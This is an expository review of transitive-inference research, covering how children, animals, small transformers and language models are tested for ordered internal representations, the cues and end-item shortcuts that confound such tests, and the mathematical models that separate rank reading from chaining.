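# Whether language models hold ordered internal representations: behavioural tests and controls for cues that reveal the order

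## What it means to hold an order, and the test that asks for it

Transitive inference means working out an unstated comparison from stated ones. Suppose a speaker says that Leo is taller than Max, that Owen is taller than Zoe, and that Max is taller than Owen. These people are invented, so a listener cannot know their heights from elsewhere. No statement compares Leo with Zoe, but the listener can still work out that Leo is taller. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example and contrasts it with a comparison that takes no effort. Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, although they have probably never thought about the two together.

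Psychologists have studied such problems for over a century, first in people and later in animals. Researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict text. When a model answers correctly that Leo is taller, the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may hold an ordered representation, an internal state in which each person has a position along one line, so that any two people can be compared by their positions. It may instead join the three statements one after another, or use a cue in the prompt that reveals the answer.

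### Orders, ranks and distances

"Taller than", applied to people who all differ in height, is a strict total order because it has three properties. It is asymmetric, so if Leo is taller than Max, Max is not taller than Leo. It is transitive, so if Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, Leo is taller than Owen. Every pair is also comparable, so one of any two people is taller. Many familiar relations lack at least one of these properties. "Ancestor of" is asymmetric and transitive, but neither of two cousins is the other's ancestor. The months of the year form a cycle, with January following December, so Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, used them as a contrast to digits and size words when looking for orders inside a language model.

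In a finite list with a strict total order, every item has a rank, its place in the order. The attribute is the property that orders the items, such as height or population, and a question's direction is the end of the attribute it asks for ("taller" or "shorter"). The rank of item x is r(x), with 1 at the top. Item x stands above item y exactly when r(x) < r(y), and the symbolic distance between them is |r(x) − r(y)|. Leo has rank 1 and Zoe rank 4, so their distance is 3. They are also the end items of this list, the first and the last.

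A system can give answers that fit an order without holding one. In *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, Moyer and Landauer (1967) asked how an adult tells which of two digits is larger, and raised as one possibility that memory stores each pair of numerals with its inequality sign. Somebody with such a table would know that 3 is less than 8 and that 8 is less than 9 as two separate facts, without placing the numbers on a line. For a list of seven items, the table needs only 21 entries. The table and the line give the same answers for every stored pair, so a test that relies on right answers has to ask about pairs left out of the table.

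### Which pairs to show and which to withhold

In the usual design, each premise, whether a sentence or a training example, compares two items next to each other in the order. The test then uses novel pairs, whose items are not neighbours and so are never compared in a premise.

Neighbouring pairs are exactly enough to fix the order. For seven items A to G, with A at the top, the six premises AB, BC, CD, DE, EF and FG determine the whole list. Without CD, the premises form two separate chains, A-B-C and D-E-F-G, and there are 35 ways to interleave them without contradicting a premise.

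Showing every pair would make the test too easy. If a learner sees all 21 pairs, A wins all six of its comparisons, B wins five, C four, and so on down to G, which wins none. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019) point out in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* that a learner that only tracks how often each item wins would then get every comparison right. Under neighbours-only training, B, C, D, E and F each win half the time, so their win rates don't show which of them ranks higher.

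The end items are still a problem. Leo comes up once, as the taller of two people, and Zoe once, as the shorter, so a listener who remembered only "Leo tall, Zoe short" would answer correctly without holding any order. Every four-item list has the same defect, because each of its novel pairs (AC, BD and AD) contains A or D. With three items, the only novel pair is AC, the two end items.

Suppose a fifth person, Ivy, is shorter than Zoe. Max has been the shorter once (against Leo) and the taller once (against Owen), and Zoe has also been each once. Max and Zoe, usually labelled B and D, have not been compared directly, and neither is at an end of the list. They are the only such pair in a five-item list, and shorter lists have none, so a clean question needs at least five items.

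| Items in the list | All pairs | Neighbouring pairs | Novel pairs | Novel, with an end item | Novel, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

A list of N items has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Of these, N − 1 are neighbours and (N − 3)(N − 4)/2 are novel pairs that include neither end item. Seven-item lists have become a common choice because they give six such pairs (BD, CE, DF, BE, CF and BF), which Jensen and colleagues call the critical pairs. These pairs span distances of 2, 3 and 4, so an experimenter can test whether accuracy changes with distance without using the end items.

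In a seven-item list, the share of novel pairs that contain an end item rises with distance, from two of five at distance 2 to two of four at distance 3, two of three at distance 4, and all of them beyond that. If end items are easy for a reason unrelated to distance, accuracy will rise with distance even if distance itself has no effect. Plotting only the six novel pairs without an end item, instead of all 15, avoids mixing the two effects.

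Papers also report different numbers of trials because they define a trial differently. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, a neural-network study that also uses seven items, reports 12 training trials and 30 test trials because it counts "A against B" and "B against A" separately.

### Where the test came from

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave children ordering problems in words. In one, Edith is fairer than Suzanne and darker than Lili, and the child has to say who is darkest (Suzanne). Children solved such problems consistently only after about age seven, and Piaget held that younger ones had not yet grasped the logic.

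Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, suspected that the younger children had forgotten the premises. *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*, by von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues, describes their experiment, which used five rods of different colours and lengths. The children could not see the lengths. They learned only which rod was longer in each neighbouring pair, for example that yellow was longer than red and red was longer than blue. They trained on the four neighbouring pairs, with a sound as feedback, until they answered reliably. They were then shown rods B and D together for the first time, without feedback, and all of them, including the four-year-olds, picked B as the longer. Later researchers have had great difficulty repeating the result with children that young, so the claim about age is shaky, but the design has held up much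 better.

The test has lasted partly because it works without language. In 1977 McGonigle and Chalmers used it with squirrel monkeys, replacing the rods with coloured tin containers and the words with rewards. The monkeys earned a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, and so on down the list. When offered B and D, they chose B. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, lists chimpanzees, rats, pigeons, pinyon jays, hooded crows, baby chicks and fish among the animals that have since passed. At least 20 species had passed by 2017, according to Jensen, Alkan and colleagues in *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*.

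The pigeon experiment, published in 1991, shows how much care the design takes. Von Fersen and colleagues began with six birds, four of which learned the neighbouring pairs well enough to continue. These four saw B and D together 12 times each and chose B an average of 87.5% of the time. Half of the original birds had learned the series in reverse, from E down to A, to guard against preferences for particular shapes. To check whether something in the apparatus was cueing the birds, the researchers also had them choose between shapes they had never seen, with no reward for either choice. The birds chose at about chance (52.5%).

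Researchers still dispute what the animal results mean. Zentall takes the variety of species that succeed as a hint that a simple learning process is enough, while Jensen and colleagues think it reasonable to interpret the same variety as evidence of cognitive mechanisms with deep evolutionary roots. Jensen and colleagues also caution that performance above chance cannot by itself show how an organism solved the task, since many procedures would produce it, including some that store no ranks.

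Moyer and Landauer timed adults choosing the larger of two digits and found that they decided faster when the difference between the digits was large (summarised in Holyoak, 1978). This was evidence against counting, because a person who counted the steps from one digit to the other should be slower when the digits are further apart. The result suggested that people compare digits in a way more like judging two lengths by eye, where a big difference is easy to see.

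Studies of animals and neural networks usually measure accuracy, either alongside response time or instead of it. In these studies, the distance effect is higher accuracy at larger symbolic distance. The reverse distance effect is lower accuracy at larger distance, as expected from a reasoner who joins premises one by one and can make a mistake at each step. The ordinary effect can be very strong in animals. Jensen and colleagues note that neighbouring pairs keep the highest error rates even after tens of thousands of training trials, although the animals have practised only those pairs.

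### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

The children and the pigeons had to remember what they had learned. A language model can get an order in two ways. An order is learned in weights when the model acquires it through training, which adjusts the numbers (weights) that determine how the model turns input into output. An order is given in context when it appears only in the prompt, and the weights don't change as the model reads it. Russin and colleagues tested language models on both. To test orders learned in weights, they asked about real ones, such as countries by population, and put no comparisons in the prompt. To test orders given in context, they ordered invented people by height and stated the neighbouring comparisons in the prompt.

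Each version has a weakness that the animal experiments lack. Nobody withholds pairs from a large model trained on general text. A tester who asks whether Peru has more people than Chile cannot rule out that some page in the training data compared them, or that the model recalls both population figures. To be sure that a pair is novel, the experimenter must control the training. Singh does this with a small transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. The items e₀, e₁ and so on have a hidden order. Singh trains the model only on the neighbours eᵢ and eᵢ₊₁, in both directions, and tests it on every pair with |i − j| > 1.

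When an order is given in context with invented names, the pairs are certainly new, but every premise is still in the prompt when the question comes. The model can therefore answer correctly by chaining through the text, as a person would with the list on paper, without drawing on anything it has stored.

### What a behavioural test observes

A behavioural test records a system's inputs and outputs: the question, the choice, and perhaps how long the choice took or how strongly the system favoured it. An inspection of internal states looks at the numbers the network computes in between. Singh, for example, takes the list of numbers that stands for each item inside the small transformer, finds the axis along which these lists differ most, and shows that the items fall along it very nearly in order of rank. Singh rightly calls this observation correlational, since a network might contain an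 ordered axis but never use it to answer. Finding out whether it does requires changing the internal states. Russin and colleagues erased the direction that encodes rank and found that accuracy on familiar pairs fell.

Behavioural evidence has a different gap, because it cannot distinguish systems that give the same answers through different internal processes. Withholding pairs and avoiding end items narrow the gap, but both precautions fail if the prompt itself reveals the order. A criterion cue is any feature of the prompt or scoring that reveals the order the tester expects, so that the model does not need an order of its own. Suppose a prompt lists the premises from the top down: Leo is taller than Max, Max than Owen, Owen than Zoe, Zoe than Ivy. A model that always picks the name that appeared first in the list will get all ten pairs right, including Max and Zoe, the only pair that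 is neither stated in the premises nor includes an end item.

This report uses "criterion cue" as a working term because papers use "cue", "shortcut" and "bias" for many other things too. Animal researchers have long controlled for such cues. In the macaque study, Jensen and colleagues put the correct picture on each side of the screen half the time, so that a monkey that preferred the left would score at chance. There are more possible cues for a language model, because the wording of the question and the format of the answer can each contain one.

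## How a novel pair can be answered, with and without stored ranks

The five people, from top to bottom, are Leo, Max, Owen, Zoe and Ivy. A system that correctly puts Max above Zoe may have compared their stored positions, followed the premises from Max to Owen and from Owen to Zoe, or picked Max because that choice has been correct more often. Two cruder methods, copying a premise and remembering the end items, can't order Max and Zoe, though remembering the end items scores well on tests that average over all novel pairs. The five methods perform differently on neighbouring pairs, novel pairs and pairs with end items, which can help a tester tell them apart.

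### Comparing two stored positions

In rank reading, the system retrieves a position for each item in the pair and picks the item nearer the end that the question asks for. It does this for stated and novel pairs alike, so every answer is right if retrieval is perfect. The distance effect comes from errors in retrieval.

Suppose that neighbours sit a spacing g apart and that each retrieved position carries an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s. For two items d ranks apart, the difference between the retrieved positions then has mean d·g and standard deviation s√2, because the variances of independent errors add. The answer is right whenever the difference comes out with the correct sign, so

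accuracy at distance d = Φ(d·g / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With g = 1 and s = 2.12, the denominator is 3. Accuracy is then 63% for neighbours, 75% at distance 2, 84% at distance 3 and 98% at distance 6. Russin and colleagues use the same curve in an appendix. They put one error on the difference instead of one on each rank, and write the result as Φ(d/σ) with σ = 3.

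An error of three ranks is large. With an error of half a rank (s = 0.5), accuracy is already 92% for neighbours and 99.8% for items two ranks apart, so it can barely rise further. A system that reads ranks precisely may show no distance effect in accuracy, so the tester has to look for one in response times or in how strongly the system favours its answer.

Because the formula assumes equal gaps between neighbouring items, it gives AB, CD and FG the same accuracy, and end items get no advantage beyond their distance from other items. *Reward Associations Do Not Explain Transitive Inference Performance in Monkeys*, by Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, fits a looser version to macaques' choices. In this version, each item has its own mean position and spread, and the animal picks at random with probability θ. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − θ/2 however far apart the items are, which suits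 animals that keep making mistakes however much they are trained.

### Joining the premises one by one

A chainer stores no positions. To compare Max with Zoe, it finds the premise in which Max is the taller (over Owen), then the premise in which Owen is the taller (over Zoe), and stops because it has reached Zoe. A pair at distance d takes d premises. If each step succeeds with probability q, all of them succeed with probability q^d. If any failure leaves the reasoner to guess,

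accuracy at distance d = q^d + (1 − q^d)/2 = 1/2 + q^d/2.

If a model answers by chaining through neighbouring pairs, recalls each link independently with probability q = 0.9, and guesses when any link is missing, its accuracy is 95% for neighbours, 90.5% at distance 2, 83% at distance 4 and 77% at distance 6. In a seven-item list from A to G, AG is therefore the hardest of the 21 pairs for this model, but the easiest for a model that compares stored ranks.

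The chainer in the appendix by Russin and colleagues fails for a different reason. It never misreads a premise, but it has between one and five steps, drawn at random for each question, and guesses if they run out. It starts from one of the two items and moves in a random direction. If it reaches the other item, it has the answer. If it reaches the end of the list first, the other item must lie on the opposite side of the starting item. For Max and Zoe, a wrong turn from Max uses few steps, because Max's neighbour in that direction is Leo, who is at the end of the list. Zoe must therefore be shorter than Max.

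Walks that set off away from the target get shorter as the two items move apart, because both items are then closer to the ends of the list. In the list that Russin and colleagues use, which has nine items and no questions about the first and last, the average walk grows only from 2.5 steps at distance 2 to 3.5 steps at distance 6. Calculated for that list, their model's accuracy is 85% at distance 2, 80% at distance 4 and 75% at distance 6. At distance 6, a walk towards the target needs six steps and always fails, so only walks that set off the wrong way succeed. Accuracy is 100% for neighbours, because the chainer takes their relation directly from the premise.

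Accuracy falls with distance in both versions. Between distances 2 and 6, it drops by 14 points when each step succeeds 90% of the time and by 10 points when the number of steps is limited. A chainer that makes no mistakes and has enough steps scores 100% at every distance, but takes longer at larger distances.

A flat accuracy curve doesn't rule out either method. If a system reads ranks on half of its trials and chains on the other half, with σ = 3 and q = 0.9, accuracy runs from 79% at distance 1 to about 87% at distances 5 and 6, because the two effects of distance mostly cancel out. Averaging over models that use different methods would hide the effects in the same way.

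Rank reading may also work on an order given in context, since a system could build the positions from the premises before it reads the question. Russin and colleagues argue that this is rarely efficient. For nine items, it takes nine operations (eight premises and one comparison), while chaining through the premises takes about 2.7 steps on an average question. Their comparison covers a single question. With five or more questions about the same list, building the ranks once takes fewer operations than chaining each time (13 against about 13.3 for five questions), so a test that asks many questions after one set of premises may favour rank reading.

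### Copying a premise, and remembering the ends

Match-and-copy is simpler than chaining. The system looks for a premise that contains both items and copies its relation. It is perfect on neighbours and at chance on every novel pair, since no premise contains both items. A looser version can undermine a test because it matches only one of the two items and copies that item's role in the premise. For Max, the result depends on which premise the system matches, but the looser version always gets Leo right.

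For end items, loose copying amounts to the end-item rule, in which the model remembers which item always wins and which always loses, and guesses when a pair contains neither. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* gives this rule as the reason only BD counts as evidence in the five-item test for children.

The rule earns a surprisingly high score. In a seven-item list it gets all nine novel pairs with an end item and, by guessing, three of the other six, for 12 out of 15, or 80%. With five items, it gets five novel pairs for certain and half a point on BD, which makes 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. For a list of N items the expected score on novel pairs is

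1/2 + (2N − 5) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)).

The rule scores 71%, 64% and 60% at N = 10, 15 and 20, the lengths Singh used to train small transformers. Those figures are a fairer baseline than 50% for a test that counts every distant pair, as Singh's does.

The end-item rule produces a distance effect even though it doesn't use distance. Its score rises from 70% at distance 2 to 100% at distance 5 because a larger share of the distant pairs include an end item. The table compares the rule with the other methods over all pairs at each distance. The rank-reading column uses σ = 3, the match-and-copy column uses the strict version, and the end-item column is for a seven-item list.

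| Distance | Rank reading | Chaining, 90% per step | Chaining, limited steps (Russin and colleagues) | Match-and-copy | End-item rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 90.5% | 85.0% | 50% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 82.8% | 80.0% | 50% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 79.5% | 77.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 97.7% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 50% | 100% |

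The rank-reading and end-item columns look similar, and with a different σ they would look even more similar. They differ on pairs without an end item, where the end-item rule stays at 50% at every distance. Russin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by never testing the end items. For pretrained language models, they present 11 items but analyse only the middle seven, which excludes two items at each end.

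### How neighbours alone can produce a line

Answering a pair by comparing ranks requires a position for each item, and a learner that sees only neighbouring pairs can get these positions by ordinary curve-fitting. For seven items, A to G, the learner can give each item a score v and answer every pair with the difference between the two scores. The six premises then require v(A) − v(B) = 1, v(B) − v(C) = 1, and so on to v(F) − v(G) = 1. Many sets of scores satisfy these equations, since adding the same number to all seven scores changes no difference. The set with the smallest sum of squares is 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3.

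The fitted margin is 2 for BD and 6 for AG. Both answers are correct, and the margin grows with distance, although neither pair was used in the fit. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues report this result in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, where they apply least-squares fitting to the serial learning task commonly given to people and animals. Their method assumes neither transitivity nor an order, yet it produces ordered scores, correct answers on novel pairs and a distance effect.

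A system that answers every pair by subtracting one score from another makes transitive choices whatever the scores are, since v(B) > v(C) and v(C) > v(D) imply v(B) > v(D). This doesn't explain why a network would answer by subtraction when it could simply memorise six pairs. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* by examining how a network represents a pair before it learns anything about the order.

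In an additive representation, the network encodes the two items separately, and its response to the pair is the sum of their contributions. Training on neighbours then produces the score differences just described. In a conjunctive representation, each pair has its own code, unrelated to the codes of other pairs that share an item. Like a lookup table, such a network can learn any set of premises, but what it learns about BC and CD doesn't help it answer BD.

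Most networks lie somewhere between the two. Lippl and colleagues found that a single number, the conjunctivity factor, determines how a model behaves on the task. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, give its formula:

α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d) / (κₛ − κ_d).

Each κ measures the similarity between the network's codes for two pairs. κₛ is the similarity of a pair to itself, κₒ the similarity of two pairs that share one item in the same position, and κ_d the similarity of two pairs that share none. If κₒ is exactly halfway between κ_d and κₛ, then α = 0 and the representation is additive. If sharing an item makes no difference, then κₒ = κ_d, α = 1 and the representation is conjunctive. Networks with one hidden layer typically have an α between 0 and 0.3, and those built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and block negative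 ones, have an α of about 0.15.

For intermediate values, Cheng and Lippl split the response to a pair into a difference between two ranks and a table entry that exists only for trained pairs. A novel pair has no entry, so its response depends only on the ranks. Norm minimisation, a preference for the solution with the smallest total squared weight, keeps the network from fitting the premises through the table alone and leaving every rank at zero. If two equally effective weights each supply half of a target of 1, their squares sum to ¼ + ¼ = ½, whereas a single weight that supplies all of it has a square of 1. Using the ranks and the table together therefore gives a smaller total squared weight, and the ranks generalise to novel pairs.

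Cheng and Lippl also consider a premise that breaks the order, such as a low-ranked item beating a high-ranked one. A purely additive model cannot store the exception. It gives all the items in the resulting loop the same rank and spreads its errors evenly over the pairs there. A partly conjunctive model can store the exception in the table, but for some settings this makes its answers to novel pairs worse.

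Lippl and colleagues found transitive generalisation under a broad range of learning rules, including ridge regression (least squares with a weight penalty) and gradient flow (an idealised version of gradual network training). Networks improve on many tasks in the "rich regime", where they reshape their hidden representations during training, but on transitive inference they generalised poorly and behaved oddly. In this regime, the preference for small weights acts on the hidden weights and yields a local code that isn't transitive. Success on the premises therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has placed the items on a line, even among networks of the same size. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports that the networks that did generalise perfectly had reached different solutions.

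### Whether the ends of the line stretch

Singh applies norm minimisation to the item vectors inside a transformer. In the idealised model, an item's score is the component of its vector along one fixed direction. Training requires neighbouring scores to differ by at least a margin γ, and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, selects the vectors with the smallest total squared length.

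Any part of a vector perpendicular to the reading direction adds length without helping a comparison, so in the best solution all the items lie on one line. The premises fix their order. If a gap were wider than γ, moving the items on one side of it inwards would reduce the total without violating a premise, so every gap equals γ. For seven items and γ = 1, the scores are again 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3.

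Singh then claims that the minimum-norm solution stretches at the ends, arguing that end items can move outwards with a smaller penalty because each appears in only one premise, while an interior item appears in two. The claim contradicts the proposition, because the problem has a single best solution, with equal gaps. Moving A from 3 to 3.5 raises the sum of squares from 28 to 31.25 and satisfies the premise about A and B no better.

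Singh's trained networks do have stretched ends, though, and a more realistic picture of training explains them. Real training doesn't impose a hard margin. It trades errors on the premises against the size of the weights. Number the scores v₁ to v_N from the top, write Δⱼ = vⱼ − vⱼ₊₁ for the gap below item j, and minimise

Σ (1 − Δⱼ)² + λ Σ vⱼ²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the top item this gives 1 − Δ₁ = λv₁. For the next item it gives 1 − Δ₂ = (1 − Δ₁) + λv₂, which equals λ(v₁ + v₂). Continuing down the list,

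1 − Δⱼ = λ(v₁ + v₂ + … + vⱼ).

Each gap equals 1 minus the penalty λ times the sum of the scores above it. Scores are positive in the upper half of the list and negative in the lower half, so this sum is largest in the middle, and the middle gaps shrink most. With seven items and λ = 0.1, the gaps from top to bottom are 0.79, 0.67, 0.61, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.79. The end gaps are 31% wider than the middle ones.

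The middle gaps are narrowest because narrowing one of them slightly brings every item nearer to the centre, whereas narrowing the gap between A and B moves only A. Narrowing a middle gap therefore reduces the penalty more. Singh's transformers minimise cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the model gives to the right answer, instead of squared error. The same steps then give 1/(1 + e^Δⱼ) = 2λ(v₁ + … + vⱼ). The left side gets smaller as a gap widens, so the middle gaps are again the narrowest.

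Because the ends are stretched, a rank reader with the gaps above and a combined retrieval error of 1 answers AB correctly 79% of the time and CD only 73%, although both pairs are neighbours. Better performance on end items can therefore come from rank reading, so it doesn't show that the system used the end-item rule. The evidence for that rule is chance performance on the novel pairs without end items.

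The calculation also applies to partly conjunctive networks. When such a network fits every premise exactly, the gap supplies Δⱼ and the table entry must supply the remaining 1 − Δⱼ. Minimising the total squared weight is then the same problem with λ = 2α/(1 − α). For α = 0.15, λ is about 0.35 and the gaps are 0.58, 0.36 and 0.26 from the end to the middle.

The network's margin is 0.62 on BD, 0.89 on BE and 1.24 on BF, compared with 1 on every trained neighbouring pair. It orders all the novel pairs correctly, and its margin on them grows with distance, but for novel pairs without an end item the margin exceeds that of the trained neighbours only once the distance reaches 4. A system that holds an order and has also partly memorised its premises should therefore show a margin that dips from distance 1 to distance 2 and then rises.

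### Strength gained from rewards

In the associative account, an item gains strength when choosing it is rewarded and loses strength when choosing it is not, and the learner picks the stronger item in a pair. If strength is simply the reward rate, B and D tie at one half after equal training on neighbouring pairs.

*Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* describes a touchscreen test of transitive inference and identifies a way that mice could come to favour B over D through rewards alone, without a stored ranking. The mice get feedback only on the item they choose. Since A is always rewarded, a mouse may soon stop choosing B against A, and so may seldom find B unrewarded. It may keep choosing D against C for longer and collect more failures. The researchers therefore calculated the ratio of rewarded choices of B to rewarded choices of D, instead of assuming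 that each was rewarded half the time.

Von Fersen and colleagues proposed value transfer theory, in which an item gains strength from its own rewards and also receives part of the strength of an item that appears with it. Suppose each item starts from its reward rate (1 for A, 0.5 for B to F, 0 for G) and adds 20% of the strength of the item just above it. The strengths are then 1 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.64 for C, 0.628 for D, 0.626 for E, 0.625 for F and 0.125 for G, so the higher-ranked item is stronger in every pair. B is stronger than D by 0.072, but D is stronger than F by only 0.003, so a noisy learner would choose well near the top of the list and hardly better than chance between D and F.

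These strengths are positions along one line, so they are an ordered representation by the definition used here, and correct answers alone don't distinguish them from ranks. The two accounts differ on what sets the positions. If reward history sets them, an experimenter should be able to rearrange the order by changing the rewards. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of reward history is how often a name appears as the winner. If a model counts wins, repeating "Zoe is taller than Ivy" fifty times in training would move Zoe above Max, whereas a stored order would not change.

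*Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2012 experiment with pigeons by Lazareva and Wasserman. After equal training on the four neighbouring pairs of a five-item list, the birds saw only D and E for hundreds of trials, with D always the rewarded choice. They still chose B over D, as consistently as birds trained equally on all the pairs. Lazareva and Wasserman also simulated several associative models, including value transfer, and the extra trials reduced these models to chance or gave them a strong initial bias towards D.

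Jensen and colleagues then gave three macaques and 33 undergraduates a harder version. Each session began with the last pair of a new seven-item list, FG, shown 40 times to the monkeys and 20 times to the students, so that choosing F had nearly always been rewarded. Next, they added the other neighbouring pairs and every pair that contained F or G.

The monkeys chose F less than half the time on the first trial that set it against a new picture. The students chose F about 80% of the time on that trial, as the reward account predicts, but corrected themselves within a few trials. But the monkeys had completed between 20 and 76 sessions, each with new pictures and each starting from the bottom pair, so they could have learned that the first winner of a session loses to whatever comes next. Jensen and colleagues reasonably interpret this as knowledge of how the task works, but knowing the task's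 routine is different from inferring an order from premises.

The students' accuracy is also consistent with some memorisation. They were slightly more accurate on neighbouring pairs than on pairs at distance 2, as a partly conjunctive system would be.

The strongest test changed the size of the rewards instead of their frequency. In the study that supplied the Gaussian model of positions, four macaques worked through seven-item lists in which higher-ranked items earned smaller rewards: one drop of water for correctly choosing A, two for B, and so on up to six for F.

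In the first experiment the monkeys saw all 21 pairs. Each item's expected value, which is how often it is correct times its reward, was 1 drop for A and F, 1.67 for B and E, 2 for C and D, and 0 for G. A learner that follows these values should fall below chance on AB, AC, AD, AE, BC and BD. When Jensen and colleagues first switched the monkeys from equal rewards to this scheme, overall accuracy held at first, then fell over several sessions. Accuracy on AB fell from nearly 80% to 40%, close to the pattern of the expected values. When the scheme returned after nine sessions of equal rewards, the same distortion appeared, but accuracy on every pair stayed at or above chance and overall accuracy ended as high as it had been with equal rewards.

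The second experiment trained the monkeys only on neighbouring pairs, with new pictures for each of 12 lists. Under the reversed rewards, F is worth 3 drops on average, E 2.5, D 2, C 1.5, and A and B one each. A learner that chose by value would be wrong on all six novel pairs that contain no end item. The monkeys scored above chance on these pairs and showed a mild distance effect. The rewards still biased their choices, lowering accuracy on early pairs such as AB and raising it on late ones such as FG.

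The researchers estimated the position each item held for the animals. In early training sessions, the results were ambiguous or the positions fitted the reward values better. In late training and throughout the tests, the positions fitted an evenly spaced line better. The researchers compared only these two patterns, so the result doesn't show whether the spacing was wider at the ends.

The macaques kept earning rewards during test sessions of up to 1,000 trials, so part of their performance may be new learning. The result also comes from only four experienced monkeys and may not hold for untrained ones. Even so, a learner driven by reward size alone should have done worst on the pairs where these monkeys succeeded. Reward size affected their choices but did not determine the order.

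Other species may use a different method. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* reports that bees rely on reward history after learning an ordered series of smells. It uses the same five-item design that monkeys and pigeons pass, so passing it doesn't show which method an animal used.

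## Small transformers and fine-tuned models trained on neighbouring pairs

An experimenter who trains a small network from scratch knows which pairs are new to it, and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) gives nearly the same control if the items are invented. In these experiments, transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs often represent the items along a line. This depends on whether the order stays the same throughout training, what the network was trained on beforehand and, in one study, when training stops.

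### One order, fixed throughout training

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to order seven images of handwritten characters, A to G. The network had two layers, both made up only of attention, the operation that lets a transformer use information from other positions in its input. Each training sequence ended with two images that were neighbours in this order, and the network had to output +1 if the first ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower. The twelve labelled pairs earlier in the sequence showed unrelated images with random labels, so the network could get the answer only from its weights.

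After 14,000 training steps, the network scored above chance at every distance between items. Its accuracy rose with distance and was highest on pairs that included an end item. It showed no clear advantage on the neighbouring pairs it was trained on, so there was no sign that it had partly memorised them.

End items raise the average score at every distance, so the network's internal states are better evidence than its scores. Geerts and colleagues recorded the final state for every pair. The axis along which these states differed most accounted for about 41% of their variance, and the pairs lay along it in order of signed distance, from GA at one end, through the neighbouring pairs in the middle, to AG at the other. Rank reading would produce this arrangement, because its answer depends on the difference between two positions.

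Singh trained one-layer networks on longer lists. A list of 15 items gives 28 training examples (14 neighbouring pairs, each in both directions) and 182 test examples. The network got the training examples right almost at once. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose later, at the same time as the item vectors moved onto a single axis. At the best point, the items' positions on that axis correlated with their ranks at 0.96. The network also favoured the right answer more strongly when the two items were further apart in the list, even though accuracy had reached its ceiling. As training continued with the same settings, accuracy on the test pairs fell and the items' arrangement along the axis deteriorated.

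Singh reports every result at the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) that scored best on the test pairs. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, but not by enough to explain Singh's. A network that used the end-item rule on a 15-item list would average 64%, and the best of 100 independent checkpoints would reach about 75%, well short of the ceiling. These networks therefore did order nearly all the items correctly at some point in training.

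The selection is a bigger problem for the claim that neighbouring pairs are enough. Accuracy on the training examples is perfect from early on, so it doesn't show when to stop. Singh chose the stopping point by looking at the answers to the withheld pairs, and that choice let information about those pairs affect the result. Singh also tried a range of weight-decay strengths for each list length, and runs without weight decay never formed a line. A cleaner procedure would choose the stopping point and the weight decay on one set of networks, then report the scores of new networks trained on different hidden orders.

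Geerts and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so their result doesn't depend on choosing the point in training where performance peaked, although they also tuned their training settings by hand.

### A new order in every sequence

The same two-layer network behaved very differently when the order changed with every sequence. In this version, Geerts and colleagues drew new images for each sequence and ranked them at random, so storing an order in the weights would not have helped. The twelve labelled pairs now gave the order, with each of the six neighbouring pairs shown in both directions, and the question repeated one of them.

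Accuracy on the training questions jumped after about 12,000 steps. Geerts and colleagues then tested the network on novel pairs, and it performed at chance unless the pair contained an end item. Adding the feed-forward layers that transformers normally have didn't help.

The network had learned match-and-copy. Attention heads are the units within a layer that look up information elsewhere in the input. In the first layer, some heads linked each label to the pair just before it. In the second, heads attended from the question to the label of the matching pair and copied it. Together, these heads form an induction circuit. To check that this circuit produced the answers, Geerts and colleagues switched off all but two of the second-layer heads. They always kept one head that the network could not do without and varied the other. Accuracy was higher when the varied head attended more strongly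 to the correct label.

They attribute the success on end items to the network memorising that an item with only one partner in the prompt lies at one end. The same pattern could arise if the network copies from partial matches, giving some weight to any premise that shares one image with the question in the same position. For AC, these premises are AB (+1), BC (+1) and DC (−1), which add up to +1, the right answer. For AG, they are AB and FG, which add up to +2. For BD, they are BA (−1), BC (+1), CD (+1) and ED (−1), which cancel out. A network that only copied in this way would therefore get end items right and perform at chance on the rest.

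The network did better when Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs among the training questions. It then answered such pairs correctly for new orders too, but without a distance effect. Because it had practised the kind of question used in the test, this result shows what the network can learn, but not what it infers from neighbouring pairs.

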